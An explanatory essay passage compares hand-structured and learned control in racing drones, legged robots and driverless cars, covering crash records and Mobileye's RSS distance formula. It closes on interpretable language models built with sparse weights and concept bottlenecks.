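*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that did not use the external cameras. It also lacked another piece of structure, the conventional controller that converted the Zurich policy's choices of total thrust and rotation rates into motor commands. Instead, a network with three layers of 64 units commanded the motors directly, 500 times a second.

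MonoRace won an international competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, using one onboard camera and motion sensors. Its fastest time for two laps of an 11-gate track was 16.56 s. It beat three human world champions, although the published results don't include either side's finishing time in the final.

The team kept more structure in the part of the system that estimates the drone's position. One network marks the gates in each image, geometry turns their corners into a position, and a filter combines this position with readings from the motion sensors. In the hardest turns, the accelerometer reached its limit of 16 g and gave readings so wrong that the drone crashed. The team therefore added a physical model of the drone, which replaces the accelerometer's readings when the two disagree too much. One controller had crashed in two of four flights before this change and finished all three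 after it. Seven flights are too few to measure the benefit precisely, but on recordings of an earlier crash, the filter with the physical model correctly calculated that the drone was about to hit the gate.

Bahnam and colleagues consider the remaining split between vision and control a weakness, because the control network assumes a perfect estimate of the drone's position. *SkyDreamer* (2025) instead trains a drone end to end from vision, on the grounds that human-designed stages can limit performance.

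Learned controllers still recover poorly from some mistakes. At the next Abu Dhabi championship, in January 2026, a drone from the Technology Innovation Institute set the fastest autonomous lap, 12.032 s according to Bernama, but lost the final to a human pilot, Minchan Kim. DroneDJ (2026) reports that the drone clipped a gate in the deciding race, with the score at four wins each, and failed to recover.

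A cautious step-by-step approach can also do well when the course is unfamiliar. Brejlová, in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*, describes the semi-final of the AI Grand Prix, where teams flew identical drones without knowing exactly where the gates would be. One drone flew into the first gate at full speed and broke apart. A Czech team's drone found one gate, flew carefully through it and only then looked for the next. It finished ninth of 15, which was enough to reach the final.

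### Physics in the simulator

Walking robots are harder to plan for than drones because the forces on them change abruptly whenever a foot lands or slips. *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes how engineers usually handled this. One module treats the robot as a single mass on a weightless leg and chooses the next foothold. A second plans a path for the foot, and a third makes the foot follow it. Engineers can tune each module separately because its output is a physical quantity, such as the height of the body. But the simplified model is accurate only for gentle movements, so the robot must accelerate slowly and keep its body upright. Developing a controller for a new robot or manoeuvre could take months.

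Hwangbo and colleagues replaced this design on ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog. They needed a simulator accurate enough for a policy trained in it to work on the real robot. Rigid-body physics describes the limbs well, but the joints are much harder to model because each contains a motor, gears, a spring and software that adds delays. An earlier physical model of such a joint had nearly 100 parameters.

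The team therefore simulated the body with known physics and the joints with a small network, trained to predict each joint's torque from its recent speeds and position errors. Collecting the training data took less than four minutes, because all 12 joints supplied data at once. On held-out data, the network's typical error was 0.74 newton-metres, compared with 3.55 for a model that assumed perfect motors.

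This simulator is a grey-box model built like the bioreactor hybrids, but the team used it only to train the policy. The policy that controls the robot as it walks is an ordinary black-box network, so the structure is in the simulator rather than the controller.

The learned part of the simulator was essential. Policies trained with perfect motors, or with a physical joint model that the team had tuned for more than a week, could not take a single step on the real robot without falling.

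The policy trained in the hybrid simulator followed speed commands with an average error of 0.143 m/s, compared with 0.231 m/s for the best earlier controller. It also used less power, 78 watts instead of 97. A second policy raised ANYmal's top speed from 1.2 to 1.5 m/s. A third got the robot back on its feet from all nine fallen positions the team tried, including one where it was almost upside down.

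Engineers still had to specify what they wanted by tuning the reward, which took about two days for walking and about a week for getting up. Getting up took longer largely because safety concerns, such as hard impacts and fast-swinging legs, were difficult to express as penalties.

### Randomised simulation

No simulator matches the real machine exactly, so designers train the policy on many slightly different machines. For each simulated run, the software draws the uncertain physical properties θ (such as mass, drag and motor strength) at random from a chosen range. Training then looks for the policy π with the highest average reward:

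J(π) = average over θ of R(π, θ),

where R is the total reward for one run.

Suppose a drone flying at 20 m/s must stop before a wall. If it can always brake at 20 m/s², it needs 10 m. A policy trained only on that braking strength may start braking 10 m from the wall, and will hit it if the real drone brakes less strongly. If training varies the braking strength by 30% either way, the weakest drone brakes at 14 m/s² and needs 14.3 m. A policy that learns to start braking at that distance is safe over the whole range, but usually brakes earlier than necessary. A better policy brakes gently at first, senses how strongly the drone responds and adjusts, so it loses less time.

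Hwangbo and colleagues trained on 30 versions of ANYmal, varying the masses of its parts by up to 15% and their centres of mass by up to 2 cm. The resulting policies worked for more than three months while other researchers changed the robot, adding about 2 kg of equipment and a joint drive with a spring three times as stiff. MonoRace's designers varied most physical properties by 40% or more. The drone flew stably during its fastest lap, even though some measured forces and motor speeds differed from the standard model's values by more than 30%.

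Randomisation offers no such protection outside the range. If the drone in the example can brake only at 12 m/s², it needs 16.7 m to stop. A policy that starts braking 14.3 m from the wall will hit it at about 7.6 m/s.

Randomising parameters such as drag and mass, however widely, also cannot prepare a policy for something the simulator leaves out. MonoRace's simulator predicted lap times well but was worse at predicting crashes, because it did not represent the errors in estimating position from camera images. It also left out other drones, and when four drones raced at once, MonoRace caught up with a slower one and flew into it.

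Even inside the range, a policy with a high average reward can still fail on rare occasions. Suppose that braking early lowers the reward by 0.2 points in every run and a crash lowers it by 10. A policy that brakes late scores better on average if it crashes in fewer than 2% of runs. A designer who finds that rate unacceptable has to raise the crash penalty or train for the worst case, and either change will probably make the policy slower.

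The MonoRace team trained several networks so that it could choose between speed and reliability. The most reliable one flew the two laps in about 23 seconds and succeeded in 88.4% of 43 flights. The team raced the fastest one against the human pilots.

### Walking robots in 2026

Learned policies have become the usual way to make advanced robots walk and balance. Boston Dynamics, Unitree and Figure have trained policies for their robots in simulation. In January 2026, Figure announced that a learned controller had replaced more than 100,000 lines of hand-written code in its humanoid.

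Some of these machines still use model-based control. In 2024, Boston Dynamics described a design for its four-legged robot Spot in which a learned policy selects settings for a predictive controller. Hwangbo and colleagues also combine a learned policy with conventional control. Their policy outputs a target angle for each joint, and a simple feedback loop in the joint moves it towards that angle.

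Structured controllers are also still used for high-speed driving. *Race to Recovery* (2026) calls reinforcement learning the strongest demonstrated approach at the limit of a vehicle's grip, but notes that model-based controllers have made full-size cars drift under control.

### What the old controllers guaranteed

Mathematicians can prove that a predictive controller is stable under certain assumptions. Let V be the cost of the best plan from the current state. If the model is exact, the machine ends up where the plan said it would after one step, and the rest of the plan is still available. The new best plan can therefore cost no more than what was left of the old one:

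V(next state) ≤ V(current state) − cost of the step just taken.

The cost keeps falling until the machine settles at its target. The proof also requires each plan to end in a state from which a known backup controller can take over safely, and the software must find a good enough plan before every deadline.

Racing drones did not meet these assumptions. Their thrust fell as the battery voltage dropped, and nobody had an exact model of the air around them at high speed. Song and colleagues add that the racing problem is nonconvex, meaning it can have false optima, which complicates both the stability theory and the software. Engineers can extend the proof to an inexact model if they know the largest possible error, but the controller must then keep a margin for that error, which slows the drone.

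The guarantees were also weak for walking robots. A proof about a single mass on a weightless leg does not cover a robot with 12 motors and heavy limbs. Hwangbo and colleagues point out that the planning modules could not account for the motors' limits, so the robot might not be able to carry out the plan.

Designers therefore gave up little proven safety when they adopted learned policies, and in Song and colleagues' tests the policy crashed less often. But designers could no longer inspect a plan before the machine moved, and faults became harder to trace to one module. An engineer can add a speed limit to a predictive controller by changing one line, whereas a learned policy may need retraining. These losses matter less in a race, where a crash usually destroys only a drone.

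Some of the lost assurance may be recoverable. MonoRace's control network takes physical quantities as inputs and has 192 hidden units, fewer than the 300 in each ACAS Xu network. It should be small enough for a solver to prove simple properties of individual commands. Proving that the drone will not collide is much harder, as it is for ACAS Xu, and MonoRace's proof would also have to cover every error in the drone's estimated position.

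A humanoid working near people needs more assurance than a racing drone. A simple shutdown system cannot provide it, because cutting the power while the robot is balancing makes it fall.

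## Driverless cars

A wrong decision by a driverless car can kill someone outside it. Companies have built different amounts of structure into their driving systems. Tesla trains one network to turn camera images into driving commands. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier to carmakers, divides driving into separate stages and uses a written safety formula. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses a large learned model that also outputs the objects it detects.

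### The modular design

For more than two decades, most developers divided driving into four stages. Perception turns sensor readings into a list of objects, each with a type, position and speed. Prediction estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking.

Engineers can compare each stage's output with reality. If they have labelled every pedestrian in a recording, they can count how many the perception stage missed, without running the planner. They can also give the planner an invented scene, such as a child stepping off the kerb, and check that it brakes. After a crash, they can find out whether the car failed to detect a pedestrian, predicted the wrong movement or chose a bad path. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's head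 of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying that Tesla began with this design because it was much easier to debug.

The object list leaves out information. In early systems, a programmer decided what to record about a vehicle, such as its type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on, and the planner received nothing else. A pedestrian looking at a phone and one watching the traffic could have identical entries. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving.

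Errors also grow from stage to stage. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) notes this weakness in modular systems that it otherwise calls reliable. Suppose perception locates a cyclist to within 0.3 m and calculates the cyclist's speed from two readings half a second apart. The speed can then be wrong by 1.2 m/s, and the position predicted for three seconds later by 3.9 m, more than the width of a typical lane. Averaging over more readings reduces the error, but a planner that receives only the best estimate cannot distinguish a reliable prediction from a poor one.

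Finally, no set of written rules covers every situation. *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving* reproduces Elluswamy's example of a large puddle that a car can avoid only by entering the oncoming lane. Entering that lane is usually dangerous, but here the road ahead is visibly clear. A person can judge this at a glance, but a programmer would need to write a rule that weighs the size of the puddle against the length of clear road, and more rules for other obstacles.

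### Tesla's end-to-end model

Tesla scrapped its modular code in about 2023. Elluswamy explained why in an October 2025 post, which Teslarati also covered in *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. He argued that human values, as in the puddle problem, are easier to learn from data than to write in code. He also said that nobody knows exactly what perception should pass to planning, and that developers of an end-to-end model don't have to decide. If the model brakes too late in training, the correction passes back through the whole network, including the layers that process the images. He added that the network takes a predictable time to reach each decision and that the approach scales better to rare situations, and he cited Sutton's bitter lesson.

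The British company Wayve also has a commercial reason for using one network. It sells driving software to many carmakers. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, its chief executive, Alex Kendall, says Wayve wants to adapt one model quickly to each carmaker rather than build a new one for each.

Mobileye's leaders replied to Tesla with an argument much like the crossover formula. In *Autonomous decisions*, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024) argue that the object list introduces bias, and that an end-to-end model avoids this bias but needs far more data. They consider the bias small enough to accept, since Waymo had built a safe driverless car with an engineered system.

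Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz illustrate the need for data with a fleet of a million cars, each driving one hour a day. Suppose 1,000 rare situations each cause a failure once in a billion hours, so that a car fails once in a million hours overall. The fleet then has about one failure a day. To make the cars ten times safer, the company must find and fix 900 of the situations, which they say would take around three years. That estimate is too low for this example, because it assumes that a new situation turns up every day. Failures become rarer as engineers fix more situations, so reaching 900 takes about 6.3 years. Nobody knows how many rare situations there are, so the true time could be much shorter or longer.

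Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also argue that an end-to-end model depends more on human rules than it seems to. Human drivers often roll through stop signs, so Tesla had to remove those examples from its training data. They think Tesla's network probably also learns to report objects, since its cars show detected objects on a screen. Learning to report objects could reduce the data a network needs. A camera records many more unusual farm vehicles at the side of the road than directly in front of the car, and a network that must identify them all learns about them sooner. However, Mobileye competes with Tesla and inferred this from outside the company.

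### Waymo's model and its separate check

Waymo has abandoned most of the old modular design too. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company calls its former collection of small models "modular spaghetti" that it could not maintain at scale. It now prefers a few large models in which the data, rather than "brittle human priors", determine what is relevant.

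Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the company's current model, which has three parts. The first reacts quickly and combines readings from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The second is slower, was trained using Google's Gemini, and interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. The third uses the results of both to predict what other road users will do and propose a path. Although the parts are separate modules, Waymo trains them together, end to end.

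The parts of Waymo's model exchange learned lists of numbers that people can't read, which avoids the loss of information in a hand-written object list. The model also outputs objects and the road layout in readable form, which Waymo uses to check the car's decisions, run simulations and score the driving.

The readable outputs don't fully explain a decision, because the planning part also receives the unreadable numbers. An engineer can confirm that the model detected a cyclist but not that it chose its path because of the cyclist. Hand-written stages didn't have this problem, because the planner could use only what was on the list.

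A separate system in the car checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any path that breaks them or risks a collision. It resembles a runtime guard. Sha's guard was simple enough for engineers to verify completely, but Waymo calls its system "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. Waymo doesn't explain in either of its posts how much of the check consists of fixed rules and how much is learned.

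Waymo also tried models with less structure. Its research prototype EMMA planned paths directly from camera images, but it estimated distances poorly and needed too much computing. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety standard at its scale (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo has not published the tests behind this claim, and Axios points out that a high safety standard also favours the company with the longest head start.

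### Mobileye, Nvidia and Wayve

Mobileye keeps more of the old structure. Its *Compound AI* (2025) describes separate models for sensing, planning and acting, combined with fixed safety logic that the system does not have to learn. For some tasks, such as locating the lane, Mobileye proposes three systems: a primary one, a guardian that checks the primary's answer, and a fallback that the car uses if the guardian rejects that answer. The combination gives a wrong answer only when at least two of the three fail. If each fails once in 1,000 times, independently of the others, the combination fails at most about three times in a million. It would fail far more often if fog blinded all three at once.

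Nvidia sells a learned planner called Alpamayo. According to TechTime's *NVIDIA's Driving Model Poses a Challenge to Mobileye*, it replaces hand-written planning but not perception or safety-critical control, so a carmaker could buy each part from a different supplier. In January 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described a car that pairs Alpamayo with a conventional driving system, which takes over when a separate evaluator's confidence in Alpamayo is too low. General Motors has a similar aim, and its *Compound AI* proposes to keep end-to-end training and add constraints, basic physics and the rules of the road.

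Even Wayve's diagram of its own design includes a "safety expert sub-system". Understanding AI could not find any details of how this sub-system works. The publication also suspects that both sides exaggerate their differences, and that Tesla and Wayve do so partly to impress investors.

### Mobileye's distance rule

Mobileye's fixed logic is called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua introduced it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) because they considered road testing too slow. They wanted to show that a car caused no more than one death per billion hours of driving. Testing this would take about 30 billion miles of driving and would have to start again after every software change. Instead, they wrote down what a careful driver must do and proved that a car which does it will not cause a crash, although other cars may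 still hit it.

The simplest rule sets the gap a car must keep from the car in front. If both cars move in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate by up to a during that time and then brakes by at least b. The front car brakes by at most B. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the front car's stopping distance.

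Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for its free RSS software, suggests a response time of 1 second, an acceleration of 3.5 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front one. Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s). During the response time, the rear car covers 15.6 m and speeds up to 17.4 m/s. It then needs 37.8 m to stop. The front car stops in 12.1 m, so the gap must be about 41 m.

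German drivers commonly keep a gap in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, which is 25 m here. Most of the difference comes from the formula's assumption that the rear car accelerates before it brakes. Without that assumption, the formula gives 26 m. Intel keeps it, partly because a car can speed up when it isn't meant to, for example on a slope.

The proof is short. Before a crash, the gap must first become smaller than d. If the rear car then responds as the rule requires, it stops or restores a safe gap before it can touch the front car. This holds only if several things are true:

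- The front car never brakes harder than B. Intel notes that modern cars can reach 12 m/s², which would raise the required gap to about 45 m.
- The rear car can always brake at b. If ice cuts its braking to 2 m/s² while the front car is still on dry road, it needs about 79 m.
- The front car does not reverse. RSS has a separate formula for cars moving towards each other.
- The measured distance and speeds are correct.

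Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined how often such assumptions might fail. Slopes, tight curves and wet brakes all reduce a car's braking, and a driver may have fitted better brakes or tyres to the car in front. They also found a case that the original formula misses. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, and the rear one can brake at 8 m/s² but the front one only at 4 m/s². With a response time of 1 second and no acceleration, the rear car would stop in 45 m and the front car in 50 m, so the formula allows a gap of zero. But the rear car gains 4 m on the front one before it slows to the same speed, so any smaller gap ends in a crash. The original proof had assumed that the rear car brakes less strongly than the front one. They extended the formula to cover this case.

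Choosing cautious values for everything would protect against most surprises but make the car useless. If B were infinite, the car would have to treat every moving vehicle ahead as stationary, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that traffic could not then flow normally. They want regulators to set the values. Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing driving conditions into narrow classes, such as a dry flat road or an icy hill, and proving safety within each. The remaining risk is that the car picks the wrong class.

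RSS does not depend on how the car chooses its path. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) uses it to decide when to switch controllers in Sha's Simplex design. But RSS and similar checks need the positions and speeds of other vehicles. A network that outputs only steering and braking cannot supply them, so its developer would have to add a separate perception system. Providing the data for these checks is the clearest safety benefit of readable intermediate outputs in driving.

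### Crash rates and investigations

Waymo publishes the largest record of driverless driving, covering more than 270 million miles in five American metropolitan areas through June 2026. Compared with average human drivers over the same distance in the same cities, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. Waymo puts the second reduction at 55 crashes, which implies that its cars had about 3 such crashes and human drivers would have had about 58.

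The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion with its own method. Its researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. By this count, Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often per mile than human drivers in four cities, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate covers roughly 50 million miles, so it is based on only about 64 crashes.

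The advantage varied by city. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* reports 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cautions that Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study, and that they often travel empty, which lowers the number of injuries without making the driving better.

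Waymo is also under investigation because its cars sometimes broke a simple rule, that drivers must not pass a school bus stopped with its red lights flashing. The company finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025 and recalled its software in December. A year later, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the fix, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

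NHTSA has not yet determined the cause. The cars may have failed to recognise the lights or the stop arm, or the check on the chosen path may have failed to apply the law. Waymo's readable outputs should help its engineers tell which failure occurred, but a separate check against traffic laws did not prevent the cars from repeatedly breaking a simple one.

Tesla's record is not comparable with Waymo's because it leaves out crashes that humans in the cars prevented. Most of Tesla's miles come from customers' cars, whose drivers must be ready to take over, and Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* notes that Tesla's robotaxi pilot in Austin began in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using the company's driving software had run red lights or entered opposing lanes.

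Even a fair comparison of Waymo's and Tesla's crash rates would not show whether Waymo's structure makes it safer. Waymo uses lidar, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies on cameras. They also operate in different places, with different amounts of human supervision. Waymo gradually moved from many small models to a few large ones, so its crash record covers more than one design. Waymo's own figures and the IIHS study both compare its cars with human drivers, not with Waymo cars that lack the readable outputs or the separate check.

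### Unfamiliar scenes in a simulator

A simulator can hold the sensors and the road constant. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. One route in each pair contained a familiar situation, and the other had the same road and traffic but one unfamiliar change, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The table shows how often five systems completed the routes successfully.

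| System | Input | Familiar routes | Changed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo (learned) | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| HiP-AD (learned) | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| TransFuser++ (learned) | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 (learned planner) | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| PDMLite-F2D (written rules) | True simulator state | 97.0% | 95.3% |

The rule-based planner did best by far, but the comparison favoured it. Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended it specifically to solve the new situations, whereas the learned systems could not train on them. The planner also received exact information that no real car has. A fair test would fix the rules before anyone designed the new situations.

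PlanT 2.0 provides better evidence about structure, and shows that a readable object list does not make a learned planner robust. The planner received a perfect list of objects, yet it lost more of its success rate than any of the camera-based systems. It had learned to go around construction sites by responding to the traffic cones. When the team removed the cones but left the large warning sign, its score on those routes fell from 100 to 0.

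Readable perception did not ensure good decisions either. On one blocked road, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle ahead but planned to continue at full speed, and it crashed. Engineers could see from its output that the fault was in planning, not perception, which is useful after a crash but does not prevent one. An independent check on the planned path could have used the detected vehicle to stop the car. In another test, a wall, usually printed with a picture of a road, blocked the way. The same check would not have helped there because TransFuser++ failed to detect the wall despite its lidar.

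These results come from a simulator with imperfect graphics and from research models much smaller than those in commercial cars. Nobody appears to have tested a modular and an end-to-end car with the same sensors and training data under the same shift in driving conditions. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* varies the driving conditions but tests only end-to-end designs. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) proposes criteria for choosing a design and compares the resulting recommendations with what developers built, which does not show which design drives better.

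### What regulators require

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which deal mainly with equipment and crash protection. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes and can investigate defects and order recalls, but it does not approve driving software in advance. Some states, including California, also require permits for driverless cars. IIHS wants a standard national system for reporting both crashes and mileage, because its researchers had to sort the crashes by hand.

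European rules require more before a car goes on sale. Under a 2022 EU regulation, the maker of a fully automated vehicle must document how the system works, show that it is acceptably safe, and submit to audits and tests. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

None of these rules requires a driving network to produce intermediate steps that a person can inspect. They regulate results, documentation and the developer's safety procedures, so a company may seek approval for an end-to-end model if it has enough evidence. Waymo has long wanted regulators to ask for a safety case, which Waymo (2023) describes as a formal explanation, supported by evidence, of why a system is safe enough. Such a case is easier to make when engineers can test a system's parts separately, but a developer could also try to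 make one from simulations and road tests alone.

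## Language models built to be readable

Language has no conservation laws to build into a model. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far, and almost any token can come next in the right context. Designers who want structure therefore impose forms that people can read, much as Waymo made its driving model output a list of objects. Some designers give the network so few connections that a person can trace them. Others route each prediction through named concepts. The makers of the most capable models have them write out their reasoning before they answer. This practice began as a way to improve the answers and turned out to help with oversight.

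### Sparse weights

An ordinary network is hard to read partly because each neuron takes input from thousands of others, and many neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern of activity that is spread over many neurons and overlaps with other patterns.

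In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to discourage such overlap by removing most of the connections. They trained small transformers on Python code, and after every training step they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They tightened the limit gradually over the first half of training, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. This is a hard constraint because a missing connection carries no signal for any input.

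The team then looked for the part of each network that did a particular job. They wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a piece of quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they pruned the network:

1. Give every node a switch. A node is a neuron or one of the channels through which layers exchange information.
2. When a switch is off, hold the node at its average activity over the training text, so that it carries no information about the current input.
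3. Train the switches to keep both the prediction error and the number of active nodes small.
4. Choose the smallest set of nodes that reaches a fixed error on the task.

The nodes and connections that remain are the circuit for that task. The error, or loss, is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives the correct answer. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86%.

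A weak model might have small circuits just because it does less, so Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with an ordinary one that predicted Python code equally well overall. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at the same task error. Setting more weights to zero in a network of fixed size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Enlarging the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both.

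Sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. If that ratio held at larger sizes, matching an ordinary model that took $10 million to train would require spending $1 billion to $10 billion on a sparse one. Better software would help, but part of the inefficiency comes from the hardware. AI chips are fast because they multiply large, full blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on full blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. Gao and colleagues conclude that their kind of sparse network can never be as efficient as an ordinary one, even on chips made for it.

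They also could not easily keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They hope to one day build a readable model as capable as GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion weights.

### A circuit that closes a string

A Python string must close with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. One sparse model picks the matching closing mark using 12 nodes and 9 connections. It relies on an attention head, a component that finds relevant earlier tokens and copies information from them. The "key" at each earlier token determines how much attention that token gets, and the "value" is the information the head copies.

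- In the first layer, one neuron becomes active at an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
- Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so it attends to the opening mark and ignores the words in between.
- The head uses the second neuron's signal as its value and copies it to the current position.
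- A positive value there makes a closing double mark more likely, and a negative value makes a closing single mark more likely.

The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. Working out a circuit like this took about a day of a researcher's time, and the team chose three tasks that looked simple.

The circuit for closing brackets was harder to trace but led to a more useful result. A flat Python list ends with one closing bracket, and a nested list ends with two. To produce the right number, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and writes two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.07. A flat list with one opening bracket in 20 tokens has an average of 0.05, and a nested list with two has 0.10, so the model gets both right. But a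 nested list with two opening brackets in 40 tokens also has an average of 0.05, so the model should wrongly write only one closing bracket.

Gao and colleagues tested this prediction on the whole network, not just the circuit, and the model did fail on long nested lists. They could also make it treat a flat list as nested by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before the list. Reading the model therefore let them predict how it would behave in unfamiliar conditions, which is much of what safety engineers want from transparency. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so the sparse structure did not make the model any more reliable on them.

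### Circuits that misrepresent the model

Few circuits have passed a test as demanding as the long-list test. Drori's *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) reproduced most of OpenAI's results on models trained on simple children's stories. It then showed that pruning can produce a circuit that the model doesn't use.

In one test, Drori pruned a model for a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's name. The model had no reason to learn this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about ten nodes. Apparently, a search that can switch off thousands of nodes can find a combination that produces almost any simple behaviour.

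Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". A model can find the right pronoun by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. Both rules work when the two people differ in gender, and Drori pruned only on sentences of that kind. The full model also chose the right pronoun 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it could not have relied on the second rule. Many of the pruned circuits got nearly all of these same-gender sentences wrong, so an engineer who read such a circuit correctly would still have misunderstood the full model.

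Drori set inactive nodes to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller but perhaps less faithful circuits. OpenAI's team had also checked that removing a circuit from the full network ruined the network's performance on the task. This shows that the circuit's nodes matter to the model, though they may work differently there than in the isolated circuit. The fault lies in the pruning method, and Drori doesn't conclude that sparse training is a mistake.

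### Single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time from a network, rather than pruning it, and recorded the passages where its predictions changed. A language model then read those passages and wrote a short program to identify where the weight mattered.

To test the program, they restored the weight only in the places the program picked out. The program passed if this undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring the weight everywhere else undid no more than 25%. It could pick out at most half of the text, so it couldn't pass by selecting everything. The table shows how many of the nonzero weights had a program that passed on text the program's author had not seen.

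| Model | Weights that are zero | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably over ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | About 99% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | About 98% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary story model | None by design | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | None by design | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports single-sample ranges of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for ordinary ones. The ten-sample figures are lower but more trustworthy, and they show a larger advantage for sparse models.

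Most nonzero weights failed even in the sparse models. Some may have clear roles that the programs could not express, because a program that only compares nearby tokens can't tell whether a phrase refers to a person. For one weight in the quote-closing circuit, the best description that used only the current token scored −0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.75 is a pass, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. The score rose to 0.83 when the program could look back eight tokens. Even a perfect score would show when a weight matters but not what it computes.

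### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck makes the model express its view of the input in terms that people have chosen. In the standard design, which *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes, one network g turns the input x into a score for each named concept, and a second network f makes the prediction from those scores alone:

prediction = f(g(x)).

Koh and colleagues popularised the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Their bird classifier first scored features such as wing colour and beak shape, then named the species. A person who sees that the model has the wing colour wrong can correct the score and get a new prediction. The classifier misclassified about 24% of photographs when the team trained its two stages separately, compared with about 18% for an ordinary network. On X-rays of arthritic knees, where doctors already used a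 good list of features to judge severity, the design did not reduce accuracy.

No such list exists for general text. The concepts "geography" and "statement of fact" fit the sentence "The capital of France is", but they aren't enough to predict "Paris". A strict bottleneck loses any information its designers didn't name. Many language models of this kind are therefore hybrids, with a second, unlabelled channel that carries the rest. The model could then send everything through that channel and ignore the concepts. To prevent this, some developers train another network, called an adversary, to recover the concepts from the unlabelled channel, and train the model to make the adversary fail. Kuang and Lin's rule for physical hybrids has the same purpose.

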